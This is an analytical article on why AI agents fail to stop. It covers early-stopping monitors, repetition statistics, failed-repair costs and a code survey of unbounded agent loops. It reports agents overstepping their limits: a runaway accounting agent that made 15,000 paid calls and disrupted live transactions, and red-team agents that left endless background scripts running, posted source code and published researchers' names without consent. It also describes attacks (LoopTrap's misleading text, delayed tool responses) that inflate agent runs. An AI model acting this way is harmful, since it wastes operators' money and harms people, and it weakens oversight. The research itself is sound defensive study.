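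Stopping the slow failures early can lose more than it saves. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on completed software repairs to predict from the last three actions whether a run would fail. They compared this monitor with general-purpose models given the same excerpts. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, where 306 of 425 runs succeeded without monitoring.

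| Monitor | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs kept | Cost of monitoring | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | 5.0% | 99.0% | \$0.44 | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 90.8% | \$4.18 | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.4% | 89.5% | \$12.90 | +38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.2% | 91.8% | \$33.20 | +116.8% |

The general-purpose models caught more failures than StopLoss, but they also stopped about a tenth of the good runs. Terra and Sol cost more as monitors than they saved. Luna saved slightly more than it cost, but it stopped enough good runs to raise the cost per success. StopLoss did better because it was cheap to run and rarely intervened, but it missed 95% of the failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the repairs, StopLoss stopped none of the 99 failing runs. Claude Opus 5 caught nearly a third of those, but its \$127 monitoring cost raised the cost per success by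 34.7%.

Whether early stopping pays also depends on what a success is worth. Suppose that it saves a share $s$ of total spending, after paying for the monitor, and loses a share $f$ of the successes. The cost per success falls whenever $s > f$. But a lost success also has a value, $v$. If the runs cost $E$ in total and produce $N$ successes without monitoring, stopping early is worthwhile only if $sE > fNv$, or

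$$v < \frac{s}{f}\times\frac{E}{N}.$$

For the StopLoss row in the table, $s$ is about 5.4% and $f$ about 1%, so the monitor pays off as long as a repair is worth less than about 5.5 times its average cost. On a second, more expensive set of repairs, StopLoss cut the cost per success by much more, 24.2%, but kept only 72.2% of the successful runs. The same calculation gives a limit of 1.6 times the average cost for that set, so an operator who valued each repair at twice its average cost would have done better to let every run finish.

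A monitor also has to use its power to stop a run. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on terminal tasks with limits of 60 steps and \$1. In some trials, a controller periodically reviewed the agent's progress, including the steps and money used against those limits. It could tell the agent to continue, investigate or try to recover, or it could abandon the run. The controller was either a set of fixed rules, a small language model or a model built for making decisions. No controller abandoned a run in any of the 189 trials that used one. Across the whole experiment, the agent failed one task, *make-doom-for-mips*, in all 15 attempts. Eleven ended at the time limit and four at the spending cap.

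## Recorded runs: how often agents repeat themselves and what failed runs cost

Agents also get stuck in runs where nobody has arranged an impossible task. How often this happens depends on what counts as being stuck.

In the joint exercise by government safety institutes, Seah and colleagues ran two open models, which they call E and F, on hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and the harder Cybench. The transcripts show that Model E made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%.

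*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found much less identical repetition. Six models worked on simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and Kraishan made one tool call go wrong in each faulty trial. The call timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed, or the tool returned a wrong value that looked normal. Depending on the fault, agents then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, but with identical arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8%.

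Other researchers count repeats even when they are not consecutive. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as a repeat from the third time the agent takes it in the same situation. Chen and colleagues count a call as a repeat if it is identical to an earlier call and returns the same result.

| Source | What counts as repetition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Same tool and arguments, three or more turns in a row | 12.4% (Model F), 28.9% (Model E) |
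| Kraishan | Same tool, any arguments, three or more calls in a row after a fault | 12.5–22.2% |
| Kraishan | Same tool and arguments, three or more calls in a row after a fault | 0.8–1.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same call and same result as any earlier step | 29.0% (Qwen3-8B with its full transcript) |
| *Stop Going in Circles* | Same action in the same situation for at least the third time | 33–64%, depending on the kind of task |

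### Why the rates differ

Kraishan's larger figure includes agents that changed their request after a failure, which is often sensible, and agents that needed the same tool several times, for instance to read three files. *EmailBench* (2026), which counts similar sequences in office tasks, notes that they may come from paging through results or looking up several people. Kraishan told agents to call one tool at a time, which makes such sequences more likely. Kraishan did not report how often these sequences occurred in trials without a fault, so the fault may not have caused all of them.

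The gap between the two measures of identical repetition has more to do with how the experiments were set up. Kraishan's fault occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so an agent that repeated the failed call would usually get an answer and have no reason to send it again. In the hacking puzzles, an agent could keep failing for as long as it kept trying.

The puzzle runs were also longer. Kraishan stopped each trial after 15 tool calls, while Seah and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens. Their failed runs averaged 133 messages. A longer run has more chances to start a loop. If every call had a 0.2% chance of starting one, loops would appear in 2% of runs with 10 calls and 18% of runs with 100.

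How often an agent repeats itself also depends on the model. Model E repeated itself more than twice as often as Model F, with the same puzzles, tools and token limit.

Exact matching can also flag an agent that is making progress. One of the loops that Seah and colleagues cite is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times into an interactive program. In a text-based game, that command could take the player somewhere new each time. Chen and colleagues' definition would exclude this case if the program's replies differed. Exact matching can also miss an agent that is stuck but never repeats a call exactly. Seah and colleagues also compared the wording of each reasoning step with the one before it, and found a similarity above 75% at some point in 55.3% of Model E's runs but only 3.6% of Model F's.

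### Repetition as a sign of failure

Runs in which an agent repeats itself often fail, but not always. In *Stop Going in Circles*, a decision model called Jev repeated itself in 44 of 134 household tasks and failed 30 of those. It failed 61 of the 64 map-reading tasks and 44 of the 51 cooking tasks in which it repeated itself. Chen and colleagues also found more failures among looping runs.

Repetition also appears to be more closely linked to wrong answers than other wasted effort is. *CARE-PO* (2026) examines 183 runs that contained redundant calls. Runs with repeated calls ended in a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 42.2% for runs with calls that added no useful information. Some runs belong to both groups, so the true difference may be larger than these figures suggest.

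A single error is a much weaker sign that a run will fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Agents reacted to at least one sign of the error while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries were also much shorter than failed attempts.

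### Giving up or running out

Models E and F also ended their failed runs differently. On Cybench, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of failed runs, compared with 19% for Model F. Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs by calling the tool for giving up, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%.

Both models could give up in the same way, so the harness alone can't explain the difference. But it did determine how many tokens Model E used by persisting. When Seah and colleagues doubled Model E's limit to 5 million tokens, it solved almost no more puzzles. Both models solved few additional puzzles after 1 million tokens, so a limit at that point would have cut the token use of Model E's longest runs by at least 60% and lost few successes.

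Model F's tendency to quit may have lowered its success rate. With the standard prompt, it solved 56.5% of the Intercode puzzles, compared with 67.5% for Model E. The experiment can't show whether Model E did better because it persisted or because it was more capable.

Problems with the test environment contributed to some failures. The instructions for one puzzle said to open `encrypt.txt`, but the file was actually called `encrypt.py`, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's.

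### What failed repairs cost

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the cost of failure in software repair. They gave four coding agents 404 bugs that each required changes in several separate places in the code, known as hunks. Each agent attempted every bug once.

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed | Input tokens in failed repairs, compared with successful ones | Average cost: success, failure | Average time: success, failure |
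|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-cli, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | +440.4% | \$0.37, \$2.02 | 2.5 min, 7.9 min |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | +44.1% | \$0.49, \$0.62 | 5.6 min, 7.5 min |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | +32.5% | \$0.17, \$0.30 | 5.2 min, 22.2 min |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | −69.4% (new tokens only) | \$1.88, \$3.69 | 5.8 min, 10.7 min |

Claude Code appears to be an exception because its failed repairs used fewer input tokens. But they cost almost twice as much, and the explanation lies in what the figure counts. Claude Code's records divide input into three types:

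- **New input tokens** are text that the provider processes without using the cache. Successful repairs averaged 799.
- **Cache-creation tokens** are text that the provider processes and stores for later requests. Successful repairs averaged 141,000.
- **Cache-read tokens** are stored text that the provider reuses when the harness sends the transcript again. Successful repairs averaged 3.62 million.

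Only the first type fell in failed repairs, to 245 tokens. Cache-creation tokens rose by 87.6% and cache-read tokens by 110.5%. Across all three types, a successful repair used about 3.8 million input tokens and a failed one 7.9 million. Failed repairs also produced 55.1% more output. Claude Code therefore follows the same pattern as the other agents when all its input is counted.

The figure for Codex may be too low for a similar reason. Codex did not record its token use, so Nashid and colleagues estimated it from the text of its prompts and responses. Their estimate was about 92,000 input tokens per successful repair, while every other agent used more than a million, including cached text. The estimate may not count the transcript again each time the model rereads it. If so, the 32.5% increase understates how much more the model read in failed repairs, which took more than four times as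 long as successful ones.

Token totals are only a rough guide to cost because prices differ by token type. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) analyzed 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software repairs. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because the provider charged little for the cached text that made up most of the input.

Loops accounted for only part of the extra spending in failed repairs. When Gemini-cli failed, it edited more and tested less. Three edits in a row made up 11.6% of its three-step sequences in failed repairs, compared with 4.5% in successful ones. When Claude Code failed, it used more of its actions for searching and fewer for editing.

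### When difficulty causes both failure and length

The bugs that agents failed to fix were also harder. They required changes that were less alike and more scattered across files, according to Nashid and colleagues' measure. Harder bugs may take longer whether or not the agent succeeds, so the higher cost of failed repairs doesn't by itself show that agents keep going after they should stop.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy problem and 60 on every hard one, whether it succeeds or fails, and solves 90% of the easy problems but only 20% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its successful runs average about 27 steps and its failed runs about 56. The failed runs are twice as long because most of them are on hard problems.

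In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tested for this effect using 9,374 recorded runs of 19 agents attempting the same 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same problem, the longer runs were more likely to succeed.

Comparing agents on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of differences between the agents. A more capable agent may both succeed more often and take extra steps to test its work. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that successful agents tended to gather more context before editing and spend more effort on testing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a given agent would succeed more often if it kept going.

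Two agents can also take a similar number of steps but use them very differently. On one problem that needed a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36 in the same harness. Claude made one edit to the source code, checked it several times and solved the problem. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

The harness also affects how long runs last. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, points out that short runs may reflect an efficient search, a rule that ends runs early or a low step limit. Comparing run lengths between agents with different harnesses doesn't show which of these is the cause.

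### Four runs of the same problem

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs that shared the same problem, model and harness. They ran eight models in OpenHands on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per problem. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2, most of which now have successors.

Of the four runs for each model and problem, the most expensive typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. The more expensive runs had many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

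The problem and the model were the same in all four runs, so these differences must come from chance and its consequences. An agent that happens to choose a bad approach early may spend more because it hasn't yet found a fix. In that case, the bad approach causes both the high cost and the failure.

The flat accuracy also doesn't prove that the last part of an expensive run was wasted. Some of these runs may have succeeded only because the agent had enough time to recover from a bad start. To find out, researchers would have to stop some runs early and let otherwise identical ones continue.

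Cost and repetition are also linked partly because each repeated view lengthens the transcript, which makes every later turn more expensive. Some repeated edits are useful, such as a correction after a failed test.

### Problems that no model solved

In Bai and colleagues' study, all eight models solved 230 of the problems and all eight failed another 100. Every model tended to use more tokens on the problems they all failed. The increase was less than 0.5 million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

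Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring, retrying and rereading because they can't reliably recognize an unsolvable task. Every model may also have spent more on the failed problems because they were harder. But difficulty can't explain why Kimi-K2's increase was so much larger than GPT-5's, because both models faced the same two sets of problems.

However, a larger increase doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at giving up. Kimi-K2 also used far more tokens on the problems it solved. If one model goes from 0.5 million tokens to 1 million and another from 2 million to 4 million, both double their token use, but the second adds four times as many tokens. Even on the problems that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats on the same file. Kimi-K2's extra token use may therefore come partly from a general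 tendency to reread files.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's data suggest that agents typically use only slightly more computation on problems that none of them can solve. All 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 problems. These made up 11% of the problems and took 12.4% of the total computation, or about 15% more per problem than the rest. The agents came from a public leaderboard, and their developers may have limited how long each run could last.

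These problems would also have been hard to identify in advance. Twelve of the 55 needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file, and human reviewers had estimated that each would take less than an hour.

### Forecasting the bill

Bai and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict their own token use. Before a repair, the agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but it had to give an estimate instead of attempting a fix. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. At that level, a straight line based on the forecasts would account for only about 15% of the variation in actual use.

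All eight models mostly guessed too low, as the models in Lin and colleagues' budget experiments had. The error was largest for input tokens. The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which could have influenced the answers. But when the researchers removed the example, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still guessed too low, and their forecasts became less accurate.

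A forecast can also cost more than it is worth. Forecasting cost more than twice as much as the repair itself with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, though less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2.

A trial run can be more informative than the agent's own forecast. Smékal varied how much detail the prompt gave and how long Kimi K3 reasoned. One run on a new problem, which cost 11 cents, was enough to predict the cost under the other settings with a typical error of 36%. Without that run, predictions from the other four problems were typically off by 161%.

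Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time. Smékal therefore tested the method's price predictions only on problems that the agent usually solves.

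## Code surveys and attacks: loops that only the model's own output can end

In about four out of five of its failed Cybench runs, Model E stopped only because it reached a token limit. Some agent programs have no such limit, so a similar model could continue for much longer. Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for a flaw they call an infinite agentic loop, in which the program can call a model or a tool repeatedly with no effective limit. Such a loop can end only if the model writes something different or something outside the program changes, such as a tool's result.

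### How IAL-Scan finds unlimited loops

Searching code for loop commands such as `while` would miss many agent loops. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a developer can connect a model step and a tool step to each other. The framework runs them in a loop, even though the developer's code contains no loop command.

Hou and colleagues' program, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it. It works in four steps:

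1. It translates the code into a common description that lists model calls, tool calls, loops, retries, stored data, exits and limits. The description takes the same form for all eight frameworks that IAL-Scan supports.
2. It turns the description into a graph. The points are parts of the program, and the arrows show which part can lead to which.
3. It looks for groups of points in which every point can reach every other, because an agent can go around such a group repeatedly. It keeps groups that contain something costly, such as a model call, or data that grows with each round. It drops ordinary loops, such as one that reads a long list page by page.
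4. For each remaining group, it identifies what decides whether the loop continues and checks whether a limit covers the whole loop.

The last step matters because a limit on an inner loop may not limit the loop around it. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most 10 turns, and a second agent sends the report back whenever it finds a fault. The cap applies to each draft separately, so if the second agent rejects 100 drafts, the first can take 1,000 turns without exceeding its cap. IAL-Scan would treat the outer loop as unlimited. It also doesn't count an exit as a limit if the model's output controls that exit.

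### A loop hidden inside a model call

One confirmed flaw is in the code that connects bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications, to models from the company Moonshot. The code sends the message history to the model, and each reply includes the reason the output ended, which is `tool_calls` if the model is calling a tool. If the call is for a web search, the code adds the call and a tool message to the history. It then sends the longer history back, and continues for as long as the reason is `tool_calls`.

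The model usually searches a few times and then writes an answer, which ends the loop. But the code doesn't limit the number of rounds or the total time, so the loop continues as long as the model outputs search calls. Each round adds to the history, so the loop would probably exceed the context window eventually and stop with an error.

The code that Hou and colleagues print also appears to allow a worse case. If the model calls any tool other than web search, the program stops handling the call without adding anything to the history. The outer loop then sends the same messages again. Because the history doesn't grow, even the context window limit would not end the loop.

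A limit elsewhere in the program might not help either. The loop is inside the function that other parts of bisheng use to call the model, so a framework that counts steps would count the whole loop as one model call.

Two other programs call the model again when its output is unusable. In LiteRAG, a planning program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it can read the result. It discards each error and has no cap on retries. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA calls the model again if the reply contains neither a tool call nor any usable text. An ordinary agent loop would end at that point because there is no tool call.

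### How common the flaw is

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that seemed to have a limit or be harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 flaws in 47 projects.

| Type of loop | Confirmed flaws | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after a failure | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
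| Workflows that lead back to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that hand work to each other or send it back | 5 | 4 |

Retries after a failure are the largest group and the closest to the behavior in the Schlesinger search. The model's output controlled whether the loop ended in 26 of the 68 cases, and retries depended on a tool's result in 28. Some cases belong to both groups.

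The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, so the survey gives no reason to think that most agent programs lack a limit. All the projects were written in Python and had at least one star on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and Hou and colleagues left out tutorials and isolated examples. Private company code may have more or fewer flaws.

The true share could be higher than 0.7%, because IAL-Scan may have missed flaws. The researchers report that 68 of the 74 loops it flagged were real flaws, a precision of 91.9%. Precision doesn't measure recall, the share of all real flaws that a search finds, so they also had OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5 search the 264 projects separately for missed flaws. These searches pointed to 239 other places in the code, seven of which contained real flaws.

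IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of 75 known flaws, or 91%, but its recall across the whole survey could be much lower. The extra searches covered only projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate loop, not the other 6,285. Codex also ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects.

The number of flaws found also depends on the language model that filters the candidates. When Hou and colleagues repeated the whole analysis twice with GPT-5.5, it recovered 64 and 60 of the 68 flaws. Three other models recovered between 41 and 54.

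The researchers confirmed the flaws by reading code, so the survey doesn't show how often these loops fail to stop in practice. A loop that could run forever may end after two rounds almost every time. A limit outside the code, such as a spending cap on the developer's account, could also stop it.

IAL-Scan also can't detect an agent that makes no progress within a properly limited loop, such as Gemini 3 Flash in the Schlesinger search.

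### How a framework's limit can fail to apply

Most of the frameworks in the survey already offer a limit, and some apply one by default. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph gives a default of 25 "super-steps" in JavaScript, and its *recursion_limit* page gives the same default for Python. In each super-step, the framework runs one or more parts of the workflow. If a run exceeds the limit, LangGraph ends it with an error. A simple agent alternates between a model step and a tool step, so 25 steps allow about 12 rounds of tool calls and a final answer.

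OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a similar limit on turns in the company's agent-building kit. A run that exceeds the limit ends with an error. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference for version 0.6.0 of the kit, lists a default of 10 turns.

Other frameworks let the developer decide whether to set a limit. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* page lists caps on turns and tokens, which apply only if the developer sets them. The caps reset each time the program calls the agent, so 50 calls with a cap of 20 turns each can use 1,000 turns. If a failed answer causes another call, the developer needs a separate limit on the number of calls.

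LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 confirmed flaws, which is surprising for a framework with a default limit. This is possibly because the limit counts steps in the workflow, so it can't interrupt a loop inside a single step. However, 21 of the 68 flaws, across all frameworks, involved a loop in the workflow itself. IAL-Scan is supposed to recognize default limits, and Hou and colleagues don't explain for each flaw why the limits didn't apply. If a default limit did cover some of these loops, they would end with an error instead of running forever.

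Developers also have reasons to raise a limit. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* page, reaching the limit is often a sign of an infinite loop, but complex workflows may reach it naturally. For those workflows, the page suggests a higher limit and gives an example of 1,000 steps, 40 times the default of 25.

Reaching a limit can also waste the work already done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the agent stopped at its turn limit and that they could not recover its output or the last tool result. OpenAI's kit lets developers supply a fallback answer for when this happens, but someone who doesn't know about that option may raise the limit instead.

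A developer can also set a limit that never takes effect. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, the setting has to be at the top level of the configuration, not in a nested section called `configurable`. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf describes a limit of 100 that worked locally but not on LangChain's hosting service, where the default of 25 applied. That mistake made the limit stricter than intended, but a developer who wants a low limit can end up with a higher one. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* page, one part of its software rejects any value below 25 and uses another configured value or the default instead.

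Moving a job to a different agent can have a similar effect. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several agents, lets a user set a maximum number of turns for a task. But according to its *MAX TURNS* page, some of its connections to other agents don't support this setting. In those cases Bernstein logs a warning and runs the task with a limit it calculates automatically, which may be higher than the user wanted.

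### Misleading text and the decision to stop

If only the model's output can end a loop, the loop runs until the model judges that it has finished. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading text could change that judgment. An attacker might put such text on a web page or in a shared document that the agent reads while working. The attacker aims to make the agent think a finished task is incomplete, without changing its answer.

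The experiment used 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. Eight models attempted them in the same simple harness. The researchers wrote ten kinds of misleading text, which gave false signs of progress, appealed to common biases, changed what the task seemed to require, or offered false rewards. They adapted each kind to each task and ran every combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model.

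For each run, they divided the number of steps the agent took by the number it took without the misleading text. The average ratio was 2.33, so an agent that normally needed 6 steps would take about 14. In the published table, the model averages range from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, but the study's text names different models as the most and least affected, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

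The effect also depended on the combination of text and model. Kimi K2 Thinking took almost three times as many steps as normal with one kind of text, but slightly fewer with three others.

Tasks with an answer that the agent could check were more resistant. One kind of text raised the number of steps 3.58-fold on technology questions but only 1.68-fold on mathematics. An agent has a reason to stop once it confirms a calculation is correct, but it can always read another source about a historical event. Being able to check wouldn't help with an infeasible task, because the check would never succeed, and a failing test could even lead the agent to continue.

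Xu and colleagues then built an automated system, also called LoopTrap, that learns how a particular model responds and adapts the text to it. This raised the average increase to 3.57-fold, with a maximum of 25-fold. The system more than doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of model-task combinations. A combination counted as a success if any attempt worked, and the system had up to 20 rounds of three attempts each, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

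These results are stronger evidence for longer runs than for endless loops, because an agent that takes 2.33 times as many steps still stops. The tools were simulated, with responses generated to suit each task, so the agents never dealt with real web pages or slow servers. The researchers measured the number of steps but not the accuracy of the answers, so some of the extra checking may have been useful.

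In optimal stopping terms, the misleading text makes another step seem more valuable. An agent that also considered the cost of each step might still stop in time. The experiment compared runs with and without misleading text, so it doesn't show whether a visible budget would reduce the effect.

The findings are relevant to the loops in Hou and colleagues' survey because many of those loops also rely on the model to stop. In the bisheng loop, the model can receive information from the web before it decides whether to search again. A misleading page could therefore prolong the search, although neither study tested this. Ordinary text might also prolong it by accident, for example if a document tells readers to verify every claim.

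### A tool that delays its result

An attacker can also prolong a run by changing how a tool responds. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools so that the agent had to make a series of unusually long calls before it received the normal result. They changed only the tools' descriptions and responses, not their names or functions.

They tested six open models on 464 tasks from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each task originally needed one tool. Mistral Large on BFCL had the largest increase, from an average of 87 output tokens per task to 57,255, or 658 times as many. Seed-32B on ToolBench had the smallest, at about 66-fold.

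These ratios partly reflect how little the models wrote in normal runs. Output under attack was fairly similar across models, between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task, while normal output ranged from 87 to 1,298. At an assumed price of \$10 per million output tokens, the 658-fold increase would raise the cost of a task from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would cost \$57,000.

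The agents usually still gave the right answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76% to 96% of runs made the long series of calls and also completed the task. With unaltered tools, the success rate was 84% to 100%. A developer who checked only the final answers could miss the problem. Other users of the same computers might notice it first, because the attack roughly halved the speed of another job running at the same time.

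The models didn't seem to recognize that anything was wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to consider whether to abort their own suspicious behavior, the models flagged fewer than 3% of these runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the long calls looked like a necessary part of using the tool. Hard limits kept the cost down, but the agents often used most of what the limits allowed.

This differs from LoopTrap, in which the agent wrongly continues after meeting its goal. Here the agent doesn't yet have the tool's result, so the task is in fact unfinished. But it doesn't check whether an answer that normally takes a few hundred tokens is worth tens of thousands. Its earlier calls are in the transcript, so it has some evidence of how much it has written. However, the agents weren't given a price or value for the answer, and a person who needed the result might also have chosen to spend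 the tokens.

The experiment used a simulated harness and fixed tool results. None of the tasks required several different tools, and an agent with a choice might switch to another tool. The six models were also less capable than the strongest current agents, and a stronger model might treat the long calls as suspicious.

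## Incident reports: runaway agents outside the laboratory

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up about \$50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on incidents that Google Cloud's security specialists have observed.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a \$50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details, drawing on Mandiant's report and a news article about it, *One runaway AI agent racked up a \$50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company had deployed the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. One record contained a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool the agent called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services. It also disrupted live transactions,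 because the company had let it write to the billing databases as well as read them. Churchill doesn't say who or what stopped the agent.

These figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of about \$3.33 each. An ordinary agent loop waits for each result before requesting the next action from the model, so this agent was probably making many calls at once. That fits Churchill's description of each attempt as a burst of calls.

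After 200 failures, long before the end, the agent had strong evidence that further calls weren't worth their price. Suppose a corrected record was worth \$100 and each call was a separate attempt. A \$3.33 call would then be worth making only if it had at least a 3.3% chance of success. If every call independently had that chance, 200 failures in a row would happen only about once in 900 cases.

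Churchill argues that the company needed a limit enforced before each paid call, and a rule that the agent hands over to a person when it can't resolve an error. At the average price, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about \$670. It might not have protected the transactions, since an agent with permission to change live data can do harm in its first few calls.

A spending alert could have come too late to stop the accounting agent. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs an action within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. With a similar delay, the agent would have finished spending long before anyone saw the first charge.

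The lack of a limit explains how the bill grew so large, but not why the agent kept trying. The transcript may have contained thousands of clear error messages, or the tool may have returned results that looked like progress. The agent may also have changed its approach each time rather than repeating the same one.

### Four attempts to cause a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) includes much more of what its agents wrote. Six agents had their own servers, email and accounts on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to break the agents, which used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors.

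The harness was OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants. After the model stops calling tools, OpenClaw calls it again when a message arrives, when a scheduled task is due, and by default every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a set phrase that OpenClaw hides from the user.

A false alarm led to the looping test. Two agents were replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The researchers later found that the agents had not been in an endless loop, because a person had prompted them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

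| What the researcher requested | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should keep checking its files until nothing had changed | Ash found one recently changed file and waited about three minutes, checking less and less often | Ash declared the files stable and stopped |
| Ash should record the time of its last check in a file, then watch that file for signs that it was out of date | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to watch it | Ash announced that the setup was complete and left both scripts running |
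| Ash should compare notes with another agent, Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly | Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation |
| Ash and Flux should each respond to every message from the other and ask a follow-up question | They exchanged messages for at least nine days, and Flux scheduled an endless check for new ones | The owner intervened |

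The first request contained a stopping rule, and Ash followed it. The last request had no end point, so Ash and Flux were doing what the researcher had asked, and no operation was failing. They also found new work for themselves by designing a protocol for coordinating agents. The relay is therefore good evidence that agents may not add a stopping rule when their instructions lack one, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to failure.

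The relay was also cheap. The agents used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, which would have cost about 60 cents at \$10 per million tokens. The bill may have been higher if that count covers only new messages, because OpenClaw also sends the agent's instruction files to the model on every turn. For comparison, a single successful repair by Claude Code in Nashid and colleagues' study used about 3.8 million input tokens, including cached text.

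### Ending a run without ending the work

Many of the hard limits that harnesses offer, such as caps on turns or tokens, would not have stopped the background scripts from the second attempt. Ash's own run ended normally once the scripts had started, and the scripts ran on the server without calling the model.

The researcher then asked Ash what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed wasted resources, conflicts between files, and processes that would be hard to stop later. Yet it left its two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. Ash had just described the problem itself, so a lack of information can't explain this. But the researcher had requested the monitoring, and Ash may have taken the question as interest in a larger system. Ash also correctly diagnosed Flux's confusion in the third attempt but did nothing to correct it.

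In another test, an agent named Ash decided to stop but could not. It had published the names of several researchers without their consent, and one of them pressed it to leave the Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute incoming messages or halt its processing, so even perfect judgment would not have let it stop. The agent that twice called its give-up tool in the hacking puzzle had the same problem.

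Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, which both used Claude Opus 4.6, also let storage fill up without telling their owner. At a researcher's request, they kept a record of their conversations with that person, and it grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, until the email server stopped working.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no concept of their own resource limits. However, the agents had unrestricted command-line access, so they could at least have checked the free space on their machines. The test doesn't show whether they would have acted on that information.

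Shapira and colleagues use a scale of agent autonomy from level 0 to level 5. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task, and a level 3 agent can also recognize when a situation exceeds its abilities and hand control to a person. They place their agents at level 2, although OpenClaw let the agents take actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions. A level 2 agent could keep working on an infeasible task because it doesn't recognize that the task is beyond its abilities.

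The agents did not usually run endlessly, though. They rarely used scheduled tasks to continue a job on their own, and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers updated the software.

Persistence also sometimes worked. In one case, an agent set up a complete email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding mistaken assumptions and working through fixes. Partway through, that run may have been hard to distinguish from one that would fail.

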